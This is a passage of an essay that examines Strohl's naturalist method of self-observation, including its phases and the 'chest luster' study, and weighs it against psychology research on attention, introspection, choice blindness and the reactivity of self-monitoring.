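|---|---|---|---|
| common and obvious | reaching for a particular outcome | The person starts observing quickly and easily. | It may happen so often that they soon have to narrow it down. |
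| exciting | a wrenching feeling with time pressure | They are more motivated to keep watching, and the excitement may have a good reason behind it. | The excitement comes from their current perspective, which may be the thing that is wrong. |
| confusing | "puppeteering myself" | It marks a known gap in their understanding, so any progress is likely to matter. | They may never work out what to look for. |

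The wrenching feeling is harder to study because it is a compound, and a person would probably have to learn to notice wrenching and time pressure separately before noticing them together. "Puppeteering myself" was Strohl's guess at what it feels like to reason in front of an audience, and Strohl wasn't sure what the phrase meant. Strohl often chooses confusing candidates but almost never recommends them for a first study.

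If a candidate is painful to watch, Strohl suggests approaching it indirectly, for example by watching moments of success instead of failure, or by studying the reluctance to look. If a candidate seems too rare, Strohl first advises waiting three days, because people sometimes underestimate how often something happens by a factor of ten. After that, the observer can look for a milder version.

### Is attention limited in the way Strohl thinks?

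Strohl doubts that people can pay more attention to everything, which makes the choice of target matter more. Replying to readers who had trouble following the instructions, Strohl proposed a conjecture called "Conservation of Attention", which is roughly that people can redistribute attention but can't increase it.

Strohl immediately added that this short version is false, since hunger probably lowers a person's total attention and caffeine may raise it for a while. The more careful version is that the body regulates how much it devotes to attention, so a lasting general increase is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, without dramatically changing how one lives. Moving attention from one thing to another is much easier. On this view, naturalists prepare to move a lot of attention quickly to a target they have chosen, rather than paying more attention overall than other people.

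Strohl bases the conjecture on personal experience and a rough model of metabolism, and cites no studies, but psychologists have studied related questions. Daniel Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973) treats attention as a limited capacity that people divide among their activities. Kahneman thought that this capacity varies with arousal, and that how much effort people put into a task depends more on its demands than on their intentions. This broadly agrees with Strohl's view, including the point that trying to be more attentive in general won't achieve much.

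Rebekah Smith tested something closer to what naturalists do in "The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory" (2003). Participants judged whether strings of letters were words, and some also had to press a key if they saw certain target words. Those given this extra task judged the strings more slowly, even when no target word was on the screen. So watching for a cue can interfere with whatever else a person is doing. However, Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues found in "Multiple Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval" (2005) that the amount of interference depends on the task, and that people sometimes respond to a cue without monitoring for it. A sufficiently distinctive cue might therefore interfere very little with a naturalist's other work.

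Training is the hardest case for the conjecture. In "Intensive Meditation Training Improves Perceptual Discrimination and Sustained Attention", Katherine MacLean and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned people to a waiting list or to a three-month retreat with about five hours of meditation a day. The retreat improved how well people saw small differences between lines and kept watching for them. MacLean and colleagues suggested that the task had become less demanding once people could see the differences more easily, so the improvement may not show an increase in attention. A three-month retreat is also the kind of dramatic change that Strohl makes an exception for.

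These experiments make the conjecture plausible but don't confirm it, because they used words and lines on a screen, and a feeling of "reaching" may behave differently. Strohl's practical advice depends only on the weaker, well-supported claim that people can't watch for everything at once.

Watching for one thing can make people miss another, as Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed in "Gorillas in Our Midst" (1999). They asked people to count the passes made by one of two basketball teams in a video, and about half of the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Viewers who followed the team in black were more likely to see the gorilla, which was also black, than viewers who followed the team in white. Someone who watches for "reaching" will probably get better at noticing experiences that resemble it, but may miss something quite different that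 matters more.

### The first days of watching

Strohl's safeguard against this is to change targets readily. At first, the person only tries to notice when the chosen experience happens and mark it with a tap, as in the practice with smells. The tap gives them a moment to observe before they respond as usual. It is most useful when they are ashamed of the experience. If someone catches themselves criticising their partner, the tap reminds them that they succeeded at noticing, even though they failed to be kind.

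A plan for what to watch may last only a day or two. Someone who snaps their fingers whenever they notice "ignoring something" might decide by evening that the important part is closer to "actively looking away", and watch for that instead. If the days of watching seem dull, they ask what the experiences lacked and look for an experience that might have what was missing.

People also find themselves tapping for things that shouldn't count. Strohl reports that these often turn out to be more important than the planned target, in Strohl's own studies and in students'. Strohl tentatively suggests that the person's perception has begun to change before their concepts have. Another possibility is that people remember the stray taps that proved useful and forget the rest. Either way, an experience must resemble the target enough to prompt a tap, so stray taps are more likely to correct a slightly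 wrong guess than to catch something as unrelated to the target as the gorilla.

This stage can take a few days, but two to four weeks is common. Strohl considers a person ready to move on when most of their questions are about one kind of experience and they would rather stay with it than look elsewhere. They then study that experience in fine detail. After that, they train themselves to notice every instance of it, as Strohl describes in *Naturalist Collection* (2023).

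## What happens between the first observations and an experiment?

Once someone has settled on an experience to watch, three phases of Strohl's curriculum remain. In Getting Your Eyes On, they look very closely at a few instances of the experience. In Collection, they learn to catch every instance. In Experimentation, if they still want to, they try doing something different when it happens. People rarely go through the phases in order. At the end of the 2023 essays, Strohl explains that a curriculum has to be fairly linear so that people can learn it, but practice draws on all the phases at once.

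### Looking closely at a few instances

"Getting your eyes on" is a mushroom hunters' phrase. Morels are brown and wrinkled, like the forest floor, so a hunter squats down and watches the first one for a full minute, without picking it, so that the next ones will stand out. Strohl imagines that this staring trains the visual system to treat morels as foreground.

In a naturalist study, the person next sets out to notice the chosen experience just once. Besides tapping, they slow down and take what Strohl calls a phenomenological snapshot, noting everything they are aware of at that moment, whether or not it seems relevant. A camera pointed at a squirrel similarly records the bark and the leaves, which a painter could leave out. A snapshot Strohl took while writing the instructions included the sound of rain from a speaker, the red-brown of a wooden door, the pressure of the keys, and a tightness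 in the chest that seemed connected to the search for the next word.

Taking a snapshot requires what Strohl calls reflective awareness, which Strohl demonstrates by asking readers whether they are thirsty. Anyone who really tries to answer has to check, and even readers who can't tell learn that they can't tell.

A snapshot captures less than the comparison with a camera suggests. It contains only what the observer noticed and managed to write down, while a photograph also keeps details that the photographer overlooked, so somebody else can find them later. Strohl concedes that the snapshot above was only a sample, and that it favored things that were easy to put into words.

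A suitable experience must be the person's own, and they must be able to notice it in a single moment, or at least within five seconds. "When my mother is frustrated with me" doesn't work because the frustration is hers. "When I see that her brow is furrowed" and "when I suspect she's frustrated" both work.

Strohl aims for three good snapshots in a week, each with a caption written the same day. Someone who notices the experience in the middle of a presentation can relive it as soon as they get a break. Someone who hasn't noticed the experience can make the target broader or more specific. Strohl once spent three days trying to catch whatever the mind does to prepare for an unpleasant sensation, and never tapped. Strohl then thought about the moment before switching on a noisy garbage disposal, compared it with waiting for the next step in a dancing video game, and decided to watch for "tensing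 up and getting ready" instead.

People often become very confused at this stage and start asking whether failure is real, or whether planning is possible. Strohl considers this an excellent sign, because if someone's concepts don't fit what happens, their first direct look at it shouldn't make sense to them. This is reasonable, but people also get confused when they look for something too vague to find, so confusion alone doesn't show that they are making progress.

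Observers are ready to move on when the experience is often on their mind, they notice related things now and then, and they have begun to relate to the topic differently. Strohl almost always returns to the choice of target at least once before reaching that point.

### Catching every instance

The few instances someone has studied closely may be unusual. In the next phase, the person learns to notice the experience whenever it occurs, including when it is faint or turns up in an unexpected place.

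The smallest version of this is to keep tapping a leg whenever the cue appears, as in the first days of watching. Any private physical signal will do, such as pressing the tongue against the teeth or wiggling a toe, but Strohl finds that a mental note gets lost among other thoughts.

The standard version in *Naturalist Collection* adds a daily tally, and the person tries to beat their own record. Strohl keeps the tally in a tiny notebook, with a few words of field notes beside the marks. People trying for a high score seek out situations where the experience occurs, so the tally doesn't measure how often it would have occurred otherwise. Strohl accepts this drawback because people with high tallies in the first week or two become far better at catching spontaneous instances in the third and fourth weeks. Practice may explain the improvement, but people who score high early might also have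 been keener or more observant to begin with.

Some people worry about rewarding each instance of an experience like extreme anger. Strohl says that those who try it anyway almost never report that their lives have got worse, but admits that the sample is small and consists of people who wanted to study naturalism. Strohl advises anyone who does get worse to stop.

With practice, people notice the experience sooner. Strohl describes four stages and compares them to tracking an animal:

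1. The person remembers the experience hours or days later, as if they had found old footprints. (This still earns a tally mark.)
2. They realise that it happened a moment ago, and the tracks are fresh.
3. They notice it while it is happening, with the animal in front of them.
4. They sense that it is about to happen, like a rustle in the bushes.

Someone who reaches the fourth stage can watch what leads up to the experience, but Strohl goes too far in claiming that they no longer have to guess how it comes about. Suppose a man's shoulders always tense before he loses his temper. The tension may contribute to the outburst, or tiredness may cause both, and he could watch the sequence a hundred times without finding out which.

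People can sharpen their observations with a loop that Strohl calls "predict, observe, update". In Strohl's one-minute demonstration, you imagine running a finger over the back of your hand, do it, compare the two, and then imagine it again. To use the loop on a mental habit, a person has to imagine how the habit feels, because a label gives them nothing to look for. Strohl's example is base rate neglect, the mistake of judging a particular case without considering how common such cases are. Nobody can feel themselves failing to consider something, so Strohl guesses at what the mind is doing instead, and describes it as "diving into the fitting-together-ness of characteristics". Raemon didn't recognise this description, but admitted having no idea what base rate neglect feels like. Strohl hadn't studied base rate neglect either, and says in a footnote that the guess is probably at least a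 little wrong.

Strohl acknowledges a weakness in the loop. When the finger touches the hand, the person knows which experience they were predicting. With base rate neglect, they have to decide whether what they just noticed is what they predicted, and a poor prediction could lead them to the wrong experience.

Daily life may also provide too few instances, or provide them when the person is busy. Strohl's solution is a "toy", a low-stakes situation that reliably causes the experience and that the person can stop and start. Strohl had noticed "holding myself in" while listening to a friend's long explanations, so the two agreed that Strohl could say "pause" at any point and "resume" when ready. To study failure, Strohl downloaded an unfamiliar strategy game.

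Collection can take from a week to a few months. Strohl suggests continuing until the daily tallies have levelled off and the predictions have mostly stopped changing. Neither sign is conclusive, since a bored observer's tally will level off too, and predictions can settle because the person has started to see what they expect. Many successful studies end at this stage because seeing the situation more clearly has resolved the problem. Strohl recommends going further only if the person feels well grounded in the topic and is still curious about how to behave around it.

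### Why experiments come last

Strohl's naturalist changes things "to create space for alternative action", which means weakening the link between a cue and the usual response until the person can choose what to do. A scientist, by contrast, changes things to test a hypothesis. Strohl also describes changing things more or less at random to fix a problem, as the family did when an old television lost its picture and they would hit the side of it, move the antenna, or stand somewhere else in the room.

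Strohl's example is a tendency to agree to proposals when overwhelmed. Strohl had learned to notice a feeling like drifting on a current just before saying yes, and a sequence of flailing, drowning and giving in before that. An experiment means choosing a different action in advance, doing it when the feeling approaches, and taking a snapshot of what follows. Strohl would begin by saying "I need a minute to think", and then try counting fingers. The action only has to be different enough that something unfamiliar might happen, even if it doesn't improve anything.

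Strohl thinks that people who start by experimenting miss the chance to see what happens by default. They also make their changes blindly, because they don't yet know which moments matter, and they design and interpret every test using the concepts they started with. The man who thinks he is lazy, for example, could test one schedule after another without ever questioning the word "lazy". Strohl says scientific experiments work best when the model behind them is clear enough to be right or wrong. When the model is too confused for that, naturalism is meant to come first.

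One reader objected that everybody starts with observation anyway, and added that observation reveals correlations, often weak ones, while experiments make them easier to see and provide evidence about causes. Raemon replied that people do observe first, but only once and badly, then form a stereotype and keep noticing the stereotype. Strohl answered that the essay wasn't meant as an argument against anything, and compared it to a book on how to grow vegetables. But Strohl is still making a claim about what works, just as a gardening writer does by recommending planting in April.

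The reader is right about causes, since the man with tense shoulders would learn more from relaxing them on some occasions and seeing whether he still loses his temper than from another month of watching. Raemon's reply supports careful observation before an experiment but doesn't show that this should take weeks. Another reader reported learning well from frequent, small experiments, and Strohl grants that changing things blindly is fine when little is at stake and the person hasn't tried to solve the problem before. Strohl's order therefore makes most sense for problems that remain after several attempts to fix them, and for cases where a careless change could do damage.

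Observing and intervening also overlap more than Strohl suggests with the slogan for the earlier phases, "Only look, do not touch". Strohl describes those phases as an attempt to replace a habitual response with observation, and says experimentation extends the same practice. By the time someone tries counting their fingers, they have been tapping their leg for weeks, so their "default" reaction may already have changed.

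### Time, notes and other people

All of this needs some empty time. Doing nothing is one of the first things Strohl asks of new students. If they go for walks, they put their phones in airplane mode and don't listen to anything, and if they commute by subway, they leave their book in the bag. Strohl reasons that people can observe directly only when nothing else has already filled the space. Students begin with the tap alone and add a notebook once tapping is easy, so that the practice doesn't become one more demand on them.

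The notes are useful only if the person goes back to them. Each evening, or when a phone app prompts them at random times, they can ask themselves what has come closest to the target experience since they last checked. In a longer review every week or two, Strohl also reads through the notes, compares them with the current story, and decides what to study next. Strohl tries to keep this review separate from observing: "I paint constellations after I have looked at the stars themselves."

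Other people can help, as Strohl's friend did by agreeing to pause. A study partner could also read the notes and suggest an explanation the observer hadn't considered. The partner would depend on the observer's account of what happened, so they could question an interpretation more easily than an observation.

### A complete study: "Hug the Query"

Strohl admits in *Spaciousness In Partner Dance* (2023) that the earlier essays had too few concrete examples, and promises to include too many for a while. *The Sense Of Physical Necessity* does so, and is about "Hug the Query", a short essay by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that advises people to look for evidence as close as possible to their question. Close evidence can make more distant evidence redundant. For example, a weather forecast no longer helps you tell whether it is raining once you look out of the window.

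Strohl didn't find the advice especially profound, and was more interested in what makes someone follow it without being told to. Someone who wants to cross a creek will step from stone to stone without instructions, and Strohl wanted to know what would make staying close to the question equally obvious.

The starting story was "I leave behind distraction when I look toward what is crucial", and the quest was "What's going on with distraction?" Strohl looked for distraction while solving problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles, and during ordinary days. Most of the time it wasn't clear whether a given moment counted. For example, Strohl's attention could avoid a problem or circle around it, and Strohl wasn't obviously undistracted in either case. After two weeks, Strohl reviewed the notes and switched to concentration, hoping to learn about distraction from its opposite.

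Strohl spent an hour looking at a candle flame, then an hour reading a mathematics textbook. On the third day, Strohl disliked a definition in the book and became so absorbed in writing a better one that the hour passed unnoticed. Strohl found that concentration came in degrees and could be painful or delightful, but couldn't tell whether any of this mattered. Strohl later described the switch from candle to textbook as overly mechanical and inefficient, having made it partly to do something future readers would understand. Strohl still counts this stage as a success because it was practice at perceiving the details of attention.

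Part of Strohl wanted to list some questions, practice hugging them and publish a short essay. Strohl thought this was probably a sound way to learn the basic skill, but distrusted the wish to be finished and began studying the word "crucial" instead. Strohl wrote one note while reading about students who mix up the two halves of an "if-then" statement. In it, Strohl began to explain why this seemed important, then stopped to record the sensations that were present. At the next review, Strohl picked this note as the best so far.

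Strohl still gave up in despair for a time. In *Closeness To the Issue*, Strohl (2024) resumed the early phases, this time using Yudkowsky's phrase as a guide to where to look. This fourth attempt led to the experience Strohl decided to collect, a warm, golden tingling in the chest that Strohl named "chest luster".

From then on, Strohl tried to forget about the essay and watch only for luster. It appeared during mathematics, exercise, building a fire, reading to a child, and estimating the caffeine in a cup of cacao. Usually it was underneath something unpleasant. In a logic text, for example, the word "abbreviation" made Strohl grumpy and inclined to skip ahead, but there was some luster beneath the grumpiness. Strohl listed the thoughts that made the luster stronger, and one of them raised a real question about what these abbreviations were, since they were neither definitions nor consequences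 of a proof.

The main result came from a puzzle about how high to turn the heat to boil a big pot of water with the least energy. Strohl felt a little luster on replacing the stove with a campfire and asking how many sticks to burn at once, and more on wondering whether an endless supply of tea lights could boil the pot. (A pot over a very small flame may lose heat as fast as it gains it.) Strohl then started to write down an intuitive answer, didn't believe it, and thought of a new test, which also felt lustrous. At the end of the note, Strohl says the feeling is about "getting closer to the things that physically necessitate the answer be what it is".

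That sentence became the new story, replacing one about avoiding distraction with one about perceiving what makes an answer true. Strohl recognises that readers may see only another phrase that could have appeared in Yudkowsky's essay, but considers the change fundamental.

Strohl observed a tingling that accompanied certain thoughts, but only inferred that it marks contact with whatever determines the answer. It might instead accompany any idea that seems promising, including ideas that turn out to be wrong. Strohl's description of this phase doesn't include a count of how often luster led to correct or mistaken answers. Poetry is also hard to reconcile with the inference, because luster grew when Strohl stopped reciting a poem by rote and began to feel its rhythm and imagery, yet nothing physically necessitates an answer there. Strohl explains that the experience of the poem is "the issue"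 a reciter should stay close to, but this stretches the concept to fit the case.

Strohl also tried to observe what comes just before luster, and estimates that these experiences last about 300 milliseconds each. To prepare, Strohl took a reaction-time test several times a day for a week. The test may well teach people what a third of a second feels like, but it can't show that they correctly remember what they felt in that time. Strohl reconstructed at least some of the descriptions a moment later.

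By the end of Collection, Strohl was using the skill automatically and considered the original goal met. The experiment was an extra and took one session. Strohl had divided the approach to luster into four steps (gathering, focusing, aiming and releasing) and planned to interrupt them in two ways, with three trials of each.

The first interruption was to recite a stanza of poetry, which Strohl chose as a neutral action, like a placebo. Each time, Strohl then had to get back in touch with the mathematical problem, and so ended up practicing how to recover the sense of physical necessity after losing it. The second interruption was to widen attention while keeping the original thought at its center. On the first trial, Strohl was writing a note in the margin and couldn't get past the words "And we". On the second trial, Strohl read a paragraph with unusual detachment and retained little of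 it. The third trial felt like daydreaming about mathematics, which Strohl thought might be useful to do on purpose.

These trials gave Strohl some new things to try, but three trials on one day, with differing results, can't establish what widening attention does. Strohl considered several explanations for the unfinished note, including that the unfamiliar exercise had been too much to do at once.

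Outsiders can check parts of this study. Strohl published the whole log, so anyone can compare the notes with Strohl's later account of them and see whether the episodes Strohl calls pivotal looked important at the time. The change in the account's wording is also on record. Because the physics puzzles have known answers, other people could write down whether they feel anything like luster before they look up the solution, then see whether that feeling predicts a correct answer. Nobody else can check whether Strohl's chest tingled. To find out whether Strohl became better at hugging the query, an outsider would need examples of how Strohl chose between close and distant evidence before and after the study.

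Strohl hoped that readers could reproduce the results. The fourth, fifth and sixth parts of the series have no comments, so if anyone has tried, they haven't reported it there. Strohl is more confident in the process than in the concepts it produced, and warns that they are still unfinished and probably flawed in some way.

### How the study of fabricated options differs

In *Investigating Fabrication*, Strohl had an easier target, Sabien's concept of "fabricated options". The cue was the word "just", as in "Why can't we all just get along?"

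On the way to a doctor's appointment in San Francisco, Strohl noticed something that seemed related to "just", took a snapshot, and wrote it down later that day. Over the next few days, Strohl thought about what it requires to "just be fine", and began to wonder why people pretend that a demanding action requires nothing. Other instances then became easier to spot. Strohl was annoyed at the weather for being warm when it could have been pleasantly cool, and another time planned to stay up late and also be well rested the next day.

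In this study, Strohl observed a word or a wish and inferred that it came with an option that didn't exist. The inference is often easy to check. Anyone who knows when Strohl went to bed and had to get up can judge whether a good night's sleep was possible, without knowing how the plan felt. They couldn't confirm that the word "just" had prompted the discovery, or that Strohl was keeping the plan's downside out of mind. But they could go through a month of someone's messages and check whether plans containing "just" turn out to be impossible more often than the others.

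## How far can people trust observation of their own experience?

One entry in a naturalist's notebook can make several claims, some much easier to check than others. Suppose a woman writes, "My chest went tight because Tom interrupted me. He was annoyed." She is reporting an experience, its cause, and a fact about the outside world. She can ask Tom whether he was annoyed, or ask a colleague who was in the room. To learn whether the interruption caused the tightness, she would have to compare meetings where he interrupts her with similar meetings where he doesn't. Nobody else can check the tightness itself. A sensor could record her breathing, but her breathing might stay the same while her chest felt tight.

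Strohl's method asks people to report their experience, but it is easy to start reporting causes as well. In Strohl's memory of the chapel, the "writhing" mind is an experience, while the promise of relief is a theory about what produced the beliefs, and Strohl used that theory to decide what to watch for next. Reporting causes is risky because the evidence against people's reports of them is considerably stronger than that against their reports of what they have just felt.

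### Explaining one's own judgments

Much of the evidence on whether people know the causes of their own behavior comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

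In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the chance, from 10% to 20% on average, that they would give the answer the researchers hoped for, such as "Tide". Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These explanations could be partly right because, as Nisbett and Wilson concede, the word pair may have been only one influence among several, and a student could correctly say that something else mattered more.

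Their most informative experiment compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were accurate about ratings of intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count. The correlation between their answers and the real effects was 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the outsiders. The readers were inaccurate about how much they liked the applicant, with a correlation of −0.31.

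Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their judgments with the same theories an outsider would use. Critics have disputed the statistics in this experiment, and a reanalysis found some evidence that the readers did know what had influenced them. But Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outsider is still a good standard for a naturalist. If a woman has spent six weeks studying why she loses her temper, her explanation should be more accurate than a friend's guess from a two-minute description.

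They also warn against mistaking one step in a process for the whole process. In an experiment from 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to set one swinging. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had solved it through an image of monkeys swinging from trees. The image may have come first, and may have helped, but it doesn't explain how he got from being stuck to having the answer. The experiment also included a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which didn't help anyone. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the hint had played any part. Strohl's attempt to catch what happens in the third of a second before "chest luster" has the same difficulty, because an experience can be vivid and come at the right time without causing what follows.

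Reports about the outside world can go wrong in a similar way. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group also insisted that these features had made them dislike him, but in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. No student could have discovered this by watching their own irritation more closely, but the researchers could by comparing the two groups.

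None of this is evidence against simple reports of experience. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have at the moment. They also point out that they didn't test the effects of interrupting a mental process, telling people to pay careful attention to it, or coaching them in introspection. A naturalist does roughly all of these.

### When someone switches the choice

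People can fail to notice when they are handed an option they rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately on only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Detection was at most 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed.

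Most participants therefore explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which can't have been the reason for their original choice. But a few described the face they had really picked, for example by praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. These people had kept some memory of their choice even though they didn't object to the switch.

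Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, tested whether guidance would help people recover more of that memory. They repeated the card trick with 30 students. After two of the three switches, they asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other switch, they gave the photograph back face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, to hear the question and see the faces again, and then asked things like "When you see the pictures, what happens?" The interviewer avoided asking "why", because it tends to lead people to justify themselves, and tried not to suggest any answers. Then the student turned over the photograph.

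Students detected the switch in 80% of the guided trials, despite the much longer wait, and in 33% of the others. Those figures include students who only mentioned it later; immediate detection was 32% with guidance and 10% without. There were only about 25 guided trials (the exact count varies within the paper), and the interviewer knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this knowledge couldn't have influenced the students, because the interviewers never described the faces and transcripts can confirm it. But a transcript doesn't record an expectant look, and someone who has discussed a photograph for half an hour may feel freer to say that it is the wrong one.

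If the result holds, it supports several of Strohl's habits, including returning to one specific moment and describing it before explaining it. Petitmengin and colleagues go further and argue that because the students remembered the moment of choice so well, their detailed descriptions of how they chose are reliable. That doesn't follow, because a shopper could remember perfectly which stockings she picked and still not know that their position influenced her. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest a better test themselves, which is to compare people's accounts of the order in which they looked at the faces with recordings of their eye movements. In a companion paper, *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2013), Bitbol and Petitmengin are more cautious, and concede that one person's report may be flawed if readers take it as a complete and objective account of a mental process.

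### Did they fail to notice, or fail to say so?

More recent work has complicated the original finding. For *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers in Tübingen and Zurich ran two computerized versions of the experiment with 64 people and switched eight choices for each. With color photographs of various scenes, participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and picked out 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, they picked out only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils also widened more after a switch than after seeing their real choice, even when they said nothing about it.

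Many participants said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment. Social pressure probably also contributes. In the three experiments of *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

But people keeping quiet about switches they noticed can't explain everything. Vogel, in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, found that choice blindness persists even when people are told to look out for switches. The Tübingen memory test doesn't prove that people noticed at the time, because someone who remembers both photographs can work out afterwards that they were switched. And wider pupils can't show whether the surprise was conscious.

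In the first experiment of the 2025 study, ten people never objected to a switch. Eight of them said afterwards that they had known they hadn't chosen the photograph in front of them, but had given reasons for choosing it anyway. This is the study's most important detail for a naturalist, because it shows that people can explain a choice fluently even when they know the explanation isn't true. Fluency and confidence are therefore not good reasons to believe an explanation in one's own notebook.

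### Can people be wrong about what they feel?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people can be wrong even about their current experience. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), he asks readers how much of what they see is clear at once. Many people say a large area is. He then suggests looking straight ahead while holding a playing card off to one side and slowly moving it toward the center. Most people are surprised by how close the card has to get before they can tell which one it is. He also asks readers to picture the front of their house and say how detailed and stable the image is. Many aren't sure, even while they are picturing it.

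His earlier study, "Do People Still Report Dreaming in Black and White?" (2003), repeated a questionnaire from 1942. In the original, 71% of students said they rarely or never saw colors in their dreams, compared with 18% in 2001. Unless dreams had changed, many students in at least one of these groups were wrong about their dreams.

These examples count against some kinds of report more than others. The students gave a general opinion about years of dreams, whereas a naturalist would write down whether last night's dream had a red door in it. The card example also corrects a general opinion, by getting people to look again, as Strohl recommends. The house example is harder to answer. If people can't say how detailed an image is while they are having it, a snapshot that describes a feeling as "warm, golden" may be more precise than the feeling was.

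Reports of thoughts raise another problem. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) that we learn about our own thoughts much as we learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. We have some extra evidence about our own thoughts, such as inner speech and mental images, but we have to interpret that too. If a man hears himself think "I should call her", he may conclude that he has decided to call, when he was only imagining it or feeling guilty. On this view he should write down the words, because "I decided to call her" is already an interpretation. Strohl's advice to record sensations before interpretations would help him, but a label like "reaching" or "holding myself in" reintroduces some interpretation.

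### Sampling experience at random

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that most people describe their experience badly, but thinks they can learn to do it better. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a person carries a beeper that goes off at random a few times a day. They immediately jot down whatever was in their experience just before the beep. Within about a day, a trained interviewer asks them about each moment and tries to keep them from generalising or explaining. Beginners often do both, so Hurlburt treats the first days mainly as practice.

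Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used the method to sample ten moments from each of 30 students for "The Phenomena of Inner Experience" (2008). Inner speech was present in about a quarter of the moments, as was each of several other kinds of experience, including feelings, and thoughts without words or images. People differed greatly, so someone who thinks in sentences and assumes that everyone else does too would be wrong about many of them.

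Researchers can roughly compare reports like these with outside evidence. For "Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand" (2016), Hurlburt and colleagues trained five people in the method and interrupted them with beeps while they lay in a brain scanner. In a region involved in hearing, activity rose when inner speech occurred by itself and fell when people silently repeated words on request. Five people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the reports reflected something real. It is also a reason for caution about Strohl's toys, because an experience that someone produces on purpose may differ from the one that bothers them in daily life.

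Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt tested their disagreement in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007) by interviewing a young woman about her sampled experiences. Hurlburt trusted many of her basic descriptions. Schwitzgebel remained doubtful about much of the detail because, even with better questions, an interviewer can't observe the experience. Similarly, when two interviewers in a study classify a sample the same way, their agreement shows that they understood the person alike, but the person could still be mistaken.

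### What counting does to the thing counted

A record can also be accurate and still misleading, because keeping it changes the behavior. Psychologists call this reactivity. Richard McFall demonstrated it in "Effects of Self-Monitoring on Normal Smoking Behavior" (1970), with students who smoked in class. He asked some to record each cigarette, and others to record each time they thought about smoking and didn't. Those who counted cigarettes smoked more, and those who counted the times they resisted smoked less. Other students secretly tracked the smoking, so the result doesn't depend on the smokers' own records.

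The effect also depends on what people think of the behavior. In "Reactive Self-Monitoring" (1974), Alan Kazdin had students make up sentences and keep count of a particular kind of response. They gave more of these responses if he had described them as desirable, and fewer if undesirable. In "The Effect of Self-Recording on the Classroom Behavior of Two Eighth-Grade Students" (1971), Marcia Broden and colleagues found a large effect outside the laboratory. A girl who began recording whether she was studying went from studying about 30% of the time to nearly 80%, according to an observer in the room.

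Strohl claims that many studies end during Collection because seeing the situation clearly has resolved it, but reactivity could also explain this. Suppose a man tallies every flash of anger for a month and ends up less angry. He may have learned something about his anger, or he may be less angry just because he was counting something he disapproves of. Kazdin's students did less of a behavior they disapproved of when they counted it, without learning anything about themselves. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare people who do the full study with people who only keep the count.

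### Comparing naturalism with experience sampling

| | Descriptive experience sampling | Naturalism |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the moment? | A random beeper | The observer, by choosing a cue |
| How long before they record it? | Seconds for the notes, about a day for the interview | Seconds for the tap, up to a day for the notes, sometimes longer |
| What guards against leading questions? | An interviewer with training in open questions | The observer's own care |
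| Is there a second observer? | Yes, for the description | Usually not |

Naturalism compares best on how soon people record an experience. Writing captions on the same day is sensible, because people seem to notice errors about their own choices less often after a delay. In *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), 32 to 35% of people failed to object when they were immediately shown a face they hadn't chosen as if it were their choice, compared with 68% when they were shown it 48 hours later. These figures come from separate experiments, so the delay may not be the only reason for the difference. Instances that a naturalist remembers only days later are therefore poor evidence of what the experience was like.

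A naturalist has less protection from leading questions, because the story and quest they spent days choosing can influence what they notice as much as an interviewer's questions could. Someone who asks every evening, "What came closest to distraction today?" will usually find something. Taking a snapshot of everything present helps, because it may preserve details that don't fit the story. Strohl's habit of reviewing the notes separately from observing also helps. A partner could help more by reading the notes without knowing the quest and saying what the notes seem to be about.

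The weakness that Strohl's habits do least to reduce is that the cue decides which moments get into the notebook. Consider a woman who watches for tension at work. After a month she has 20 notes, and her manager was in the room for 18 of them. It looks as if her manager makes her tense. Now suppose that a beeper had sampled 100 moments from the same month, with these results:

| | Tense | Not tense | Share tense |
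|---|---|---|---|
| Manager in the room | 18 | 72 | 20% |
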